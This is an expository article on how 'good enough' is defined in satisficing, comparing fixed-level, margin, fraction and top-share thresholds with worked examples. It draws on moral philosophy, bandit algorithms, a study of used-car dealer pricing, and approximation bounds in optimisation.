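# Absolute, relative and quantile thresholds in definitions of satisficing

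## Four ways to define good enough

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which is called optimizing. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, introduced the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in his 1956 paper "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". Economists, engineers and moral philosophers have since adopted it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "good enough". Some mean that an option reaches a fixed number, others that it is close to the best or high in the ranking. In a single decision these definitions can give exactly the same result, which is probably why people so often treat them as one idea.

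### Simon's threshold

Simon set out the formal idea in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a year before the word "satisficing" appeared. He objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes, and know what each action will lead to, or at least the probability of each result. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed a payoff scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a person selling a house who treats $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call that boundary an aspiration level.

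Simon himself raised the obvious objection that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the threshold, yet any sensible seller would prefer the $25,000. He answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also suggested that the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation where extra money matters less and less. Only the first answer applies to thresholds generally, because it depends on what the chooser can know. A seller considering $16,000 has no $25,000 offer to compare it with, and may never get one.

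A threshold also saves computation. Simon borrowed a distinction from linear programming, the mathematics of planning under constraints, between testing whether a plan satisfies the constraints and finding the best plan that does. If the planner asks only that the payoff exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more constraint to test. Once a plan passes, the planner doesn't have to find out whether a better one exists. Simon used chess to get a rough measure of the saving. In two middle-game positions, he estimated that the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

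Two decades later, in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described satisficing as one of two ways to keep a decision model computable. The modeller can simplify the world until the model's optimum can be computed, or keep more of the real world in the model and accept decisions that are good enough and take a reasonable amount of computation. According to the 1955 paper, the second approach works provided someone can set the required payoff "reasonably". It therefore depends on what kind of threshold is used and how it is set.

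### The four rules

The menu is the set of options open to the agent in a given choice, and U(a) is the value of option a. The best achievable value, or optimum, written U*, is the highest value of any option on the menu. The acceptable set contains the options that meet the threshold.

Simon distinguished the alternatives objectively available to a chooser from the smaller set that the chooser considers. U* can differ between the two sets, since the best of six flats that a tenant has viewed may be much worse than the best flat in town. A rule that requires an option to be "close to the best" therefore has to specify which set it refers to.

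The fixed-level rule accepts an option if its value is at least L, a number set independently of the menu. L is Simon's aspiration level, and the rule is also called absolute satisficing or absolute-level satisficing.

The margin rule accepts an option if its value is within a set amount ε of U*. Mathematicians and economists call this ε-optimality. The fraction rule accepts an option if its value is at least a set fraction c of U*. This rule makes sense only if the value scale has a meaningful zero.

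The top-share rule, also called the quantile or percentile rule, accepts an option if it ranks in the top share q of options. Measuring that share requires a reference distribution, which gives each option a weight. The weights may be equal, or they may reflect how likely a person would be to choose each option. Formally, the rule accepts an option a if B(a) < q, where B(a) is the total weight of the options strictly better than a.

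Suppose an agent faces ten options worth 2, 5, 11, 20, 34, 47, 58, 71, 86 and 100, all with equal weight. U* is 100.

| Rule | Accepts option a if | Setting | What the setting demands here | Settings that accept the same options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | U(a) ≥ L | L = 70 | a value of at least 70 | above 58, up to 71 |
| Margin | U(a) ≥ U* − ε | ε = 30 | at least 100 − 30 = 70 | from 29 to just under 42 |
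| Fraction | U(a) ≥ c × U* | c = 0.7 | at least 0.7 × 100 = 70 | above 0.58, up to 0.71 |
| Top share | B(a) < q | q = 30% | fewer than three better options | above 20%, up to 30% |

All four rules accept the options worth 71, 86 and 100 and reject the rest, so someone who sees the agent take the option worth 86 learns nothing about which rule it follows. As the last column shows, even someone who knew the rule could not infer its exact setting from the choice.

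None of the rules determines which member of the acceptable set the agent takes. Simon's house seller takes the first satisfactory offer. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of a reference distribution ranked by expected utility. An agent could also take the best member every time, which would make it an optimizer in practice, whatever its threshold.

### Where the distinctions came from

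Simon was describing how people and firms decide, but the distinction between absolute and relative thresholds comes from moral philosophy, where the issue was how much good a person has to do. Consequentialists judge whether an act is right by the value of its consequences, and the maximizing version accepts only the act with the best consequences. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Turri writes in *Satisficing* that a satisficer must then explain whether "good enough" is an absolute minimum or depends on the options available at the time.

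Hurka (1990), in *Two kinds of satisficing*, argued that Slote's phrase was ambiguous between these two readings. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2004) states them most clearly. Absolute-level satisficing requires an outcome above some absolute threshold of goodness. Comparative satisficing requires an outcome reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The two agree when the current situation is fairly far below the threshold and the agent's best option would raise it somewhat above. The ten-option menu with a level of 70 is such a case if the agent starts from somewhere low.

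Absolute-level and comparative satisficing differ in two kinds of case. In the first, no option reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 120, absolute-level satisficing, as Hurka understands it, requires the agent to do everything possible, so only the option worth 100 will do, while comparative satisficing still allows the options worth 71 and 86. In the second, things are already above the threshold before the agent acts. Absolute-level satisficing then requires no improvement, while comparative satisficing still requires a reasonable share of whatever improvement is possible. Hurka favours absolute-level satisficing for subjective values such as pleasure, and maximizing for objective ones such as knowledge and achievement.

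The bare fixed-level rule permits no choice when no option reaches the level, as with U(a) ≥ 120 on this menu. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) quotes a definition by the philosopher Ben Bradley, a critic of satisficing, that solves this problem with a second clause. Under that definition, an act is right if its utility is at least n or if it maximizes utility. Simon instead let the aspiration level fall when search kept failing. The margin and top-share rules avoid the problem because the best option on a finite menu always passes them. The fraction rule does too, as long as U* is not negative.

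"Comparative" still covers more than one rule. Bradley's comparative definition, which Rogers also quotes, counts an act as right if its utility plus n is at least the utility of the best alternative. This is the margin rule with n in place of ε. Hurka instead refers to a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent can make, which is a fraction rule measured from the present situation rather than from zero. If the present situation is worth 20 and U* is 100, the largest possible improvement is 80, and requiring 70% of it sets the cutoff at 20 + 56 = 76. The option worth 71 fails under this rule, although it passes at 70% of U*.

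*Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (Vallentyne 2006) argues that morality requires only sufficient value and lists some ways to fix what is sufficient. One is a percentage of the maximum feasible value, for example 80%. Another is a percentile rule, under which an option must be at least as valuable as 80% of the feasible options. Both depend on the menu, but they can admit different options. On the ten-option menu, 80% of the maximum is 80, which admits 86 and 100. The percentile rule also admits 71, because 71 is at least as valuable as eight of the ten options, including itself. If the option itself is not counted, 71 is at least as valuable as only seven of the other nine, about 78%, and it fails. Vallentyne was giving illustrations and did not need to settle whether an option counts itself, but anyone applying a percentile rule to a short menu does.

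### Is satisficing the same as ε-optimization?

Economists often describe satisficing with an aspiration level as equivalent to ε-optimization, the margin rule. Given a level L no higher than U*, let ε = U* − L. Then U* − ε = L, so the same options satisfy U(a) ≥ L and U(a) ≥ U* − ε. With L = 70 and U* = 100, ε is 30, as in the table.

This is correct on one fixed menu, where a level can also be converted into a fraction by setting c = L / U*. The choice of level can even turn satisficing into optimizing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives rewards that vary randomly around its own average. The paper sets the satisfaction level midway between the highest and second-highest true averages, so only the best arm can satisfy the agent. On the ten-option menu,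 the corresponding level is 93, halfway between 86 and 100, and only the best option is acceptable.

But the conversion uses U*, so it works only for the menu that supplied U*. If an eleventh option worth 150 is added, the level of 70 still accepts 71, 86 and 100, as well as the new option, while the margin of 30 now requires at least 120 and accepts only the new option. Restoring the match would mean raising ε from 30 to 80, then choosing yet another ε for the next menu. A margin recalculated for every menu to keep the cutoff at 70 is really a fixed level. So for any single menu, and any level within reach on it, some margin gives the same acceptable set, but the claim is false for rules that an agent carries from one choice to the next.

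### What the threshold applies to

When outcomes are uncertain, a threshold is stricter if it applies to every possible outcome than if it applies to the expected value. If an option yields 60 or 100 with equal chance and the threshold is 70, the expected value of 80 passes but the worse outcome does not. Simon used the stricter rule, which requires an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The bandit literature tends to use averages. In the basic model in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the agent stops exploring once some action's mean reward is above the aspiration level.

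A threshold can also apply to a whole policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) examines whether a player has a strategy that keeps the total cost, with later costs discounted, below a given value in every possible play. This test can't be applied to a single move. A threshold of 70 per move is different from a threshold of 70 for the whole game, so whoever writes a specification has to state which one applies.

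### Two questions about any threshold

The margin and fraction rules give no cutoff without U*, the best achievable value, or an estimate of it. That can be hard to obtain. Bandit researchers usually score an agent by its regret, the expected gap between the reward it received and the most it could have received, but *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out that only an omniscient agent could compute regret, because the optimum is unknown. An agent with a fixed level can check its options without knowing U*. The top-share rule doesn't need U* either, but it needs the reference distribution and a way to place an option within it. The person who sets a threshold may need U* even when the agent applying it does not. For example, the midpoint level in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* looks like a fixed level from the agent's side, but the experimenters could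 set it only because they knew the true averages of the two best arms.

A fixed level changes only when somebody revises it. A margin cutoff rises and falls one for one with U*, and a fraction cutoff moves by c times as much. When U* rose from 100 to 150, the margin cutoff rose by 50 and the fraction cutoff, with c = 0.7, rose by 35. A top-share cutoff depends on the reference distribution, so adding many poor options can lower it even if U* doesn't change.

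## Setting a fixed level and revising it

The fixed-level rule accepts any option worth at least L, so somebody has to choose L before the search begins. L can come from a need. In the example in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, an animal must find food about once every two days to survive, so it needs a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time. L can also come from past results, such as the sale price of the last similar house, or from an outside standard. As examples of outside standards, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, mention cloud operators who must answer 99% of requests within a time limit and retailers who aim to have every product in stock 90% to 95% of the time.

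The agent then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the level. If it finds none after a set amount of searching, it lowers the level and keeps searching. Economists and psychologists call this revision "aspiration adaptation". The procedure needs three settings: the starting level, the amount of searching before a change, and the size of the change.

Suppose an agent faces the ten-option menu with a starting level of 90, which it lowers by 10 after every three failures. It meets options worth 34, 71 and 20, and lowers the level to 80. It then meets 58, 5 and 47, and lowers the level to 70. The option worth 71, which failed earlier, would now pass. If it is still available, the agent can go back for it. If it is gone, as a refused house offer usually is, the agent keeps looking and ends up with 86 or 100.

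### How used-car dealers do it

*How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market* (Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2025) looks for this procedure among German used-car dealers. A dealer's asking price works as a fixed level, because the car goes to the first customer willing to pay it. U* is the most that any customer would pay, which the dealer doesn't know. Simon's house seller receives whatever the buyer offers, but a dealer receives only the asking price, so a low price brings in less than U* even if the customer willing to pay the most arrives first.

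The data came from Autoscout.de, the largest online used-car market in Europe. For 15 months from December 2010, Artinger and Gigerenzer recorded the asking prices of two BMW models, the 320 and the more expensive 730. They grouped cars that matched on 27 advertised attributes, with mileage rounded to the nearest 10,000 km, to see how each price ranked among those of nearly identical cars. They followed 16,356 cars at 628 dealers from first listing to last, and separately interviewed 55 dealers.

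On a scale from 0 for the cheapest matching car to 1 for the most expensive, the average dealer's starting price was 0.46. Only about 12% of dealers started at or near the bottom. The 511 dealers who changed their prices waited 33 days and cut them by 3.4% on average, and 97% of all price changes were cuts. A cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, produced three patterns.

| Pattern | Dealers | Share of cars | Average starting price (0 to 1) | Days at each price |
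|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts at a constant interval | 320 (51%) | 64% | 0.47 | 24 |
| Cuts at a shrinking interval | 171 (27%) | 31% | 0.51 | 47, then 40, then 37 |
| Never cuts | 117 (19%) | 3% | 0.38 | no change |
| Fits no pattern | 20 (3%) | 2% | – | – |

The paper's headline figure is that 97% of the dealers use an aspiration-level heuristic, a simple rule of thumb built around a level. This is the total of the first three rows, and it includes dealers who set a level and never revised it. Dealers who revised their level in a regular pattern make up 78%. The true share could be higher, because some dealers who never cut a price may have sold their cars before a cut was due. Those dealers had only about four tracked cars each, and half of all the tracked cars were gone within 21 days.

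Dealers seem to wait for enough evidence that a price is too high before they cut it. Holding times were about 3% shorter for each additional competitor in the region, and also for each additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. More customers and more visible rival prices would give a dealer that evidence sooner. But all the recorded features of the market, the dealership and its cars together accounted for less than 8% of the variation in holding times. In the interviews, 88% of dealers said they considered a change after a fixed interval, and 70% said they checked online platforms or market surveys before deciding how much to cut.

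When a level falls with time, identical items can have different levels. For 14% of the cars, the same dealership offered a matching car at a different price on the same day, typically because only one had been on the lot long enough for a price cut.

The procedure also appears to be profitable. Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated an average profit of 18% per car, compared with 7% if the dealers had randomized their prices as in a standard equilibrium model. The estimate assumes that each car sold at its last advertised price. Nobody observed what each customer would have paid, so how far the dealers fell short of the best achievable price is unknown.

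### What it takes to choose a level

An agent can test options against L without knowing U*, but choosing L is harder. A useful level is feasible (at least one option reaches it) and nontrivial (at least one option doesn't).

Checking either condition doesn't require the exact value of U*. A single option that has reached L proves that L is feasible, because U* must then be at least L, and a single option that has fallen short proves that L isn't trivial. Proving that no option can reach L requires an upper bound on U* that is below L. Past results are therefore a convenient source of levels, because a level that has been reached before is still feasible if the menu hasn't changed. A level based on need may not be feasible, because the animal has to eat every other day however poor the feeding grounds are.

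A more exact aim requires more knowledge, and in a bandit problem the agent learns what an arm is worth only by trying it. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* analyses a rule that subtracts the level from each arm's average reward so far, multiplies the result by the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.7, the scores are 7 × (−0.3) = −2.1 and 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2, so the agent tries the second arm, about which it knows less. With a level of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the first arm even though the second has the higher average. The agent therefore explores while every average is below the level, and favours familiar arms that are good enough once some average is above it.

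If some arm's true average exceeds the level, an agent following this rule eventually chooses only such arms. For a level midway between the best and second-best true averages, which makes satisficing the same as optimizing, the paper derives a finite limit on the agent's total regret, however long it plays. Without information about the rewards, an agent's regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of steps. According to a footnote, the derivation uses approximations, so the limit may be inaccurate, though it held up in simulations.

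The improvement comes from what the person setting the level already knew about the two best arms. Only the best arm exceeds the level, but the agent still has to find out which arm that is.

### How sure the agent must be

When rewards vary randomly, the agent can't read an arm's value off one try, so a level alone doesn't settle when it should stop. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Paul Reverdy, Vaibhav Srivastava and Naomi Leonard add a second setting, δ, the amount of doubt the agent tolerates. The agent is satisfied with an arm once it believes, with probability above 1 − δ, that the arm's true average m is at least L. The paper's measure of failure at a single step is the expected satisficing regret:

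R = max(L − m, 0) if P(m ≥ L) ≤ 1 − δ, and R = 0 otherwise.

With a level of 70, an agent that picks an arm averaging 58 incurs a regret of 12 at each step until it is confident enough. Picking an arm averaging 86 adds no regret, because the measure counts only shortfalls below the level.

If δ = 0, the agent never stops exploring, because no finite number of noisy rewards can make it certain that an arm is acceptable. With any δ above 0, it can settle on acceptable arms after a finite time. But the regret measure can understate the harm of tolerating doubt, because P(m ≥ L) is the agent's own belief. If δ is 0.05 and the agent is wrongly 96% sure that the arm averaging 58 is acceptable, the formula records no regret even though the agent falls 12 short at every step. Most later work counts every shortfall, whatever the agent believes, which amounts to setting δ = 0.

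The paper also covers agents that need each reward, rather than the average, to be good enough. An animal that makes many small finds in a day can rely on the average, but one that gets a single chance a day can't. For such agents, the designer chooses a level for the single reward and a required success rate, for example at least 70 on 90% of occasions. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the success rate depends on how many standard deviations the average lies above the level. An arm with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 is two standard deviations above 70 and succeeds about 98% of the time. An arm with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 20 is only one above and succeeds about 84% of the time, so it misses the 90% requirement despite its higher average.

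### When some option meets the level

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard also argued that if an agent demands certainty, its satisficing regret must grow without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this is wrong. They had relied on a result about agents that have to find every arm above the level, but a satisficer needs to find only one.

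Michel's simplest algorithm tries each arm once. After that, whenever at least one arm's average so far reaches the level, the agent plays the arm with the highest average, and otherwise it picks an arm at random. Write Δᵢ for the distance by which arm i falls below the level, and Δ* for U* − L, the distance by which the best arm exceeds it. If Δ* is above zero, the total expected satisficing regret never exceeds

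Σ (Δᵢ + 2/Δᵢ + 2Δᵢ/Δ*²),

where the sum runs over the arms below the level. The number of steps doesn't appear, so the limit is the same for a thousand steps as for a billion. An arm below the level may look good for a while, but playing it produces the evidence that exposes it. An agent that demands certainty still never finishes checking. It can do nearly all of its checking on an arm that is in fact good enough.

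The formula also gives a much higher limit when the level is ambitious. Suppose the values on the ten-option menu, divided by 100, are the average rewards of ten arms, with rewards between 0 and 1. A level of 0.70 gives a limit of about 117. A level of 0.95 gives about 4,200, nearly all of it from the last term, because the best arm is now only 0.05 above the level and the agent can easily mistake it for one that falls short. These are worst-case limits and an actual run may do much better, but the guarantee weakens quickly as L approaches U* and disappears at L = U*.

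Arms just below the level cause trouble too, because of the term 2/Δᵢ. That is a serious problem when the menu is continuous, as when a shop can charge any price, since some options then fall short by almost nothing. Feng and colleagues avoid it with an algorithm called SELECT, which works in rounds:

1. Run an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm for a while, then draw one of its choices at random as a candidate.
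2. Try the candidate a set number of times.
3. Keep using it for as long as a cautious estimate of its average, the lower confidence bound, stays at or above the level. When the estimate drops below, start a new and longer round.

A candidate slightly below the level tends to fail the cautious test quickly, so the agent doesn't spend a long time proving a tiny shortfall. SELECT's limit on satisficing regret depends on how far the best option exceeds the level, not on how narrowly the others miss it, even when the menu is infinite. Feng and colleagues also proved that with K arms, no algorithm can guarantee a regret of smaller order than K/Δ*. A more demanding level therefore raises the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends the approach to problems in which the agent has limited resources, again using rounds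 of searching, repeated sampling and testing.

All of this assumes that the arms don't change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, studied arms whose averages stay constant for a period and then shift at a time unknown to the agent. If even one shift is possible, no algorithm can guarantee constant satisficing regret, even when some arm exceeds the level in every period. The best guaranteed regret then grows with the number of stable periods multiplied by the logarithm of the number of steps. An agent that knew when the shifts would come could avoid the logarithm by restarting a standard algorithm at each one. Constant regret is also possible if at least one arm always meets the level and no arm that meets it ever stops doing so. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand steps and a million, so the practical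 loss may be small, but someone setting a level for a changing market still shouldn't rely on the constant limit.

### A level out of reach

If L is above U*, no option can satisfy it. A long search without success suggests this, although bad luck can look the same for a while. Satisficing regret then grows by at least L − U* per step, even if the agent always picks the best option. For a level of 120 on the ten-option menu, that is at least 20 per step. Researchers therefore use ordinary regret to judge the agent instead.

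An impossible level can also damage the search itself. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* examines the scoring rule from *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* and shows that it is equivalent to estimating each arm's value as

(1 − share) × L + share × average so far,

where "share" is the fraction of all tries that went to that arm. The level serves as the agent's guess about arms it has neglected. Suppose L is 120. An arm that averages 86 and has received 20% of the tries gets an estimate of 113.2. An arm that averages 20 and has received 5% gets 115, so the agent prefers the much worse arm. After a few more tries its estimate falls, another neglected arm overtakes it, and exploration never settles.

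The harm is limited when the level is only slightly too high, and it grows as the level rises. The rule keeps the number of tries multiplied by the shortfall roughly equal across arms, so over time each arm's share of tries is inversely proportional to its shortfall. On the ten-option menu, the best arm gets about 83% of the tries at a level of 101, about 28% at 120, and about 11% at 1,000, where the agent largely ignores what it has learned and chooses almost at random.

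One remedy is to lower the level. In the simulations in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, an agent that adjusted its level from what it observed had lower regret. The size of each cut can limit how far the level falls below U*. Suppose the agent starts above U*, examines the whole menu at each level, and lowers the level by d whenever every option fails. The last failed level was above U*, so the first feasible level is less than d below U*. From a start of 120, a cut of 25 lowers the level to 95, and only the option worth 100 passes, while a cut of 50 lowers it to 70, and three options pass. The agent has in effect followed a margin rule without knowing U*. By the same reasoning, a dealer who cuts the price by 3.4% loses at most about 3.4% of the previous price by cutting too far. This holds only if the keenest customer had a chance to refuse the previous price, which a 24-day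 wait doesn't guarantee.

The other common remedy is the clause "otherwise maximize", as in Bradley's definition. Michel turns this into an algorithm. For each arm, the agent computes an upper confidence bound, a generous estimate that the true average probably doesn't exceed. While at least one bound reaches L, the agent looks for a satisfactory arm. When all of them are below L, it switches to UCB1, a standard maximizing algorithm that picks the arm with the highest bound. This keeps satisficing regret constant if the best arm exceeds the level, and otherwise limits ordinary regret to logarithmic growth, as UCB1 does. In a simulation with 20 arms, a best average of 0.95 and a level of 1, Michel's algorithm did better than UCB1 for a long time before their regret converged. When every candidate keeps failing, SELECT restarts its maximizing algorithm for longer and longer runs, so it needs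 no explicit switch. Its ordinary regret matches that of the maximizing algorithm up to logarithmic factors.

The "otherwise maximize" clause makes the rule depend on U* again. An agent can't know that it should maximize until it has evidence that U* is below L, and then it has to find the best option. The clause also makes a carelessly set level hard to notice. On the ten-option menu, an agent with a level of 10,000 and this clause chooses the same option as an optimizer. If the level was meant to save effort or keep the agent from maximizing, it is better to lower the level, or to have the agent stop and report that no option was good enough.

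### A level that everything meets

A level that is too low produces no failures, so the usual measures don't reveal it. If L is 2 on the ten-option menu, every option passes and satisficing regret is always zero. The agent takes the first option it examines, which gives it 43.4 on average if the options arrive in random order. With a level of 70 it examines 2.75 options on average and gets 85.7, and with a level of 93 it examines 5.5 and gets 100. Raising the level from 2 to 70 nearly doubles the average result and adds fewer than two examinations, so a level of 2 is a poor choice unless examining an option takes a lot of time, effort or money.

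Signs that the level is too low are that searches nearly always end at the first option and that choices change when the order of the options changes. A designer can also let the agent examine a few more options after it has stopped, just to see how many would have passed. In the used-car market, the equivalent sign is a car that sells almost at once. The dealer can no longer raise the price of that car and can only ask more for the next one.

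In Simon's 1955 paper, the level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. The increases need a stopping point, which a need or an outside standard can provide. Without one, the level rises after every success until something fails, and an agent that keeps doing this on a stable menu ends up with a level near U* and becomes a slow optimizer. A level based on a genuine need may not have to rise at all, since an animal that finds enough food at every feeding ground may just live in favorable surroundings.

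### A tolerance zone around the level

Simon's two-valued payoff changes abruptly at the level, so with a level of 70, an option worth 69.9 counts as a complete failure. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) allows some slack. It starts with a step function that is 0 up to the level and 1 above it, then accepts any utility function that stays within a tolerance ε of this step everywhere. For example, a function that gives 0.2 for outcomes up to 3 and 0.8 for outcomes above 3 is within 0.2 of a step at 3. This ε is a tolerance in utility and is unrelated to the ε of the margin rule.

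If ε is below 1/2, a utility function can have only one level. Suppose a function had levels at both 3 and 5. An outcome of 4 is above the first level, so its utility must be within ε of 1, but it is also below the second, so its utility must be within ε of 0. No number is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1. At ε = 1/2, the level need not be unique, because a function that assigns 1/2 to every outcome fits any level.

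The zone is stricter than the phrase suggests. With ε = 0.2, utility can be at most 0.2 at the level and must be at least 0.8 immediately above it, so it still has to jump by at least 0.6. A function that rises gradually doesn't qualify for any ε below 1/2. One of the paper's examples fails this condition. A consumer's utility rises in a straight line from 0.05 at quality 6 to 0.95 at quality 7, and Li and colleagues describe the function as within 0.1 of a step at 6.5. Just above 6.5, however, utility is about 0.5, well short of the step's value of 1. The uniqueness theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to this consumer.

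Li and colleagues score an uncertain option by the probability that its outcome exceeds the level, plus the tolerance ε times the length of the range of outcomes. Options compared on the same range all get the same addition, so the tolerance doesn't change their ranking.

If near misses, say options worth between 65 and 70, are acceptable, it is simpler to set the level at 65. If they are doubtful because the measurements are noisy, the agent can use two levels, accepting options worth at least 70, rejecting those below 65, and retesting those in between.

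## Setting a margin or a fraction below the best value

The margin rule and the fraction rule both measure an option against U*, but an agent can often apply them without finding the best option. It can instead use an upper bound, a number B that it knows to be at least U*. If U(x) ≥ B − ε, then U(x) ≥ U* − ε too, because replacing B with U* cannot raise the cutoff. In the same way, an option worth at least c × B is worth at least c × U*. The bound works as a certificate that anyone can use to check that the option is good enough.

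### A bound in place of the optimum

Some bounds come from the scale. Nobody can score above 100 on a test marked out of 100, so a score of 94 is within 6 points of the best score in the class, however many papers are still unmarked.

More often the planner has to compute the bound. A common method is to relax the problem by dropping one of its constraints, solve the relaxed problem, and use its optimum as B. Every option in the original problem is still allowed in the relaxed one, so B can't be lower than U*.

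Suppose a truck can carry 10 tonnes and a haulier can load any of three machines: a press (6 tonnes, worth 64), a lathe (5 tonnes, worth 45) and a pump (4 tonnes, worth 30). The press and the pump together weigh exactly 10 tonnes and are worth 94. To get an upper bound on the best value, the haulier imagines that machines can be cut up, with each piece keeping its share of the value. The best load would then be the whole press and four fifths of the lathe, worth 64 + 36 = 100. The press and the pump are therefore within 6 of the best value and worth at least 94% of it. With a margin of 10, or a fraction of 0.9, the haulier can stop there.

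With a margin of 5, this bound isn't good enough, but the haulier can improve it by splitting the problem into two cases. If he leaves the lathe behind, the best load is the press and the pump, worth 94. If he takes the lathe, 5 tonnes are left, and even 5 tonnes of the press would add only 53.3, for a total of 98.3. No load can be worth more than 98.3, so the load worth 94 is within 4.3 of the best, which is inside the margin. Optimization software repeats this splitting, a method called branch and bound, until the gap between the bound and the best option found so far is within the user's tolerance.

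The cost of continuing the search is a sensible starting point for the margin ε. When the bound is 100 and the haulier has a load worth 94, further planning can gain at most the gap of 6, so it isn't worth doing if it would cost more than that.

### What a loose bound costs

The press and the pump are the best load, since the press and the lathe together are too heavy and the lathe and the pump are worth only 75. The whole gap of 6 arose because the bound was higher than the best value. A haulier who insisted on a margin of 5 had to do more work even though the load was already the best.

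If B exceeds U* by s, testing an option against B with a margin of ε is the same as testing it against U* with a margin of ε − s. If s is greater than ε, even the best option fails. On the ten-option menu, where U* is 100, a margin of 30 and a fraction of 0.7 give the following results.

| Bound B | Margin cutoff (B − 30) | Accepts | Fraction cutoff (0.7 × B) | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 71, 86, 100 | 70 | 71, 86, 100 |
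| 110 | 80 | 86, 100 | 77 | 86, 100 |
| 125 | 95 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 140 | 110 | none | 98 | 100 |
| 150 | 120 | none | 105 | none |

An agent with an upper bound of 150 on the best value will look at all ten options and accept none. It can't tell from this whether the bound is loose or whether it has missed a better option, so it either keeps searching or tries to tighten the bound.

These errors are all safe, because a loose upper bound never lets in an option that is too far below the best. An estimate of U* that may be too low can let in such an option. The best value seen so far is the worst estimate to use, because the option that supplied it always passes. An agent that has seen only 5, 20 and 34 would conclude that 34 is within 30 of the best, when it is actually 66 below it.

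### Ratios guaranteed in advance

The haulier could show how good a load was only after finding it. Some methods come with a proof that anything they return will be within a set ratio (which computer scientists call an approximation ratio) of the best.

Suppose a building has six junctions in a row, joined by five corridors. A guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there, and the manager wants to watch all five with as few guards as possible. This is a case of the vertex cover problem: given a set of points and lines between them, find the smallest set of points that touches every line. A simple method never uses more than twice the smallest number:

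1. Pick any corridor that nobody is watching yet, and put a guard at each end of it.
2. Repeat until there are no unwatched corridors.

No two of the picked corridors share a junction, because a guard at the shared junction would already have been watching the second corridor. Mathematicians call such a set a matching. Every arrangement needs at least one guard on each picked corridor, and no guard can be on two of them. So if the manager picks k corridors, even the smallest arrangement needs at least k guards, and the manager's arrangement uses 2k. Since the aim is to use as few guards as possible, k is a lower bound on the smallest number of guards, and it plays the same part as B.

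A bound doesn't have to come from the method that produced the option. If the junctions are numbered 1 to 6 and the manager picks corridor 2–3 and then 4–5, four guards watch everything, and at least two are necessary because the two corridors are separate. If the manager instead picks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, there are guards at all six junctions. This arrangement is worse, but it gives a better bound, because three separate corridors need at least three guards. The four guards from the first attempt are therefore at most one more than necessary. Three are in fact enough, at junctions 2, 4 and 5.

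A ratio of two is also the best we can expect from an efficient method that works on every network. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that vertex cover is NP-hard to approximate within any fixed ratio below two, a result listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). An efficient method with a ratio of 1.9, for example, would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the strongest previous result of this kind ruled out only ratios below √2, about 1.41. The limit of two also follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about the difficulty of approximation. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture at the same time, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean,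 a language for computer-checked proofs. If each line joins k points instead of two, a similarly simple method guarantees a ratio of k, and *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (2026) proves that any smaller fixed ratio is NP-hard to achieve when k is at least four.

A related problem, Max-Cut, shows the same limit for the fraction rule. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm guarantees about 0.878 of the best possible number, and the OpenAI collection includes a proof that guaranteeing any higher fixed fraction is NP-hard. Probably no efficient method, therefore, can guarantee 95% of U* on every input. Requiring 95% may still be reasonable for a particular input, where a good solution and a tight bound can show afterwards that the requirement has been met.

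### When the agent has to learn the values

The haulier knew what each machine was worth, but an agent in a bandit problem sees only noisy rewards. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions*, study a guarantee that allows for this noise. An (ε, δ) procedure must stop and name one arm whose true average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best. Researchers call such a procedure "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

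The δ in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* concerned the agent's belief. The δ here limits how often the procedure fails, and the limit must hold whatever the true averages are. It doesn't limit how bad the chosen arm is when the procedure fails, so δ should be small if some arms are dangerous.

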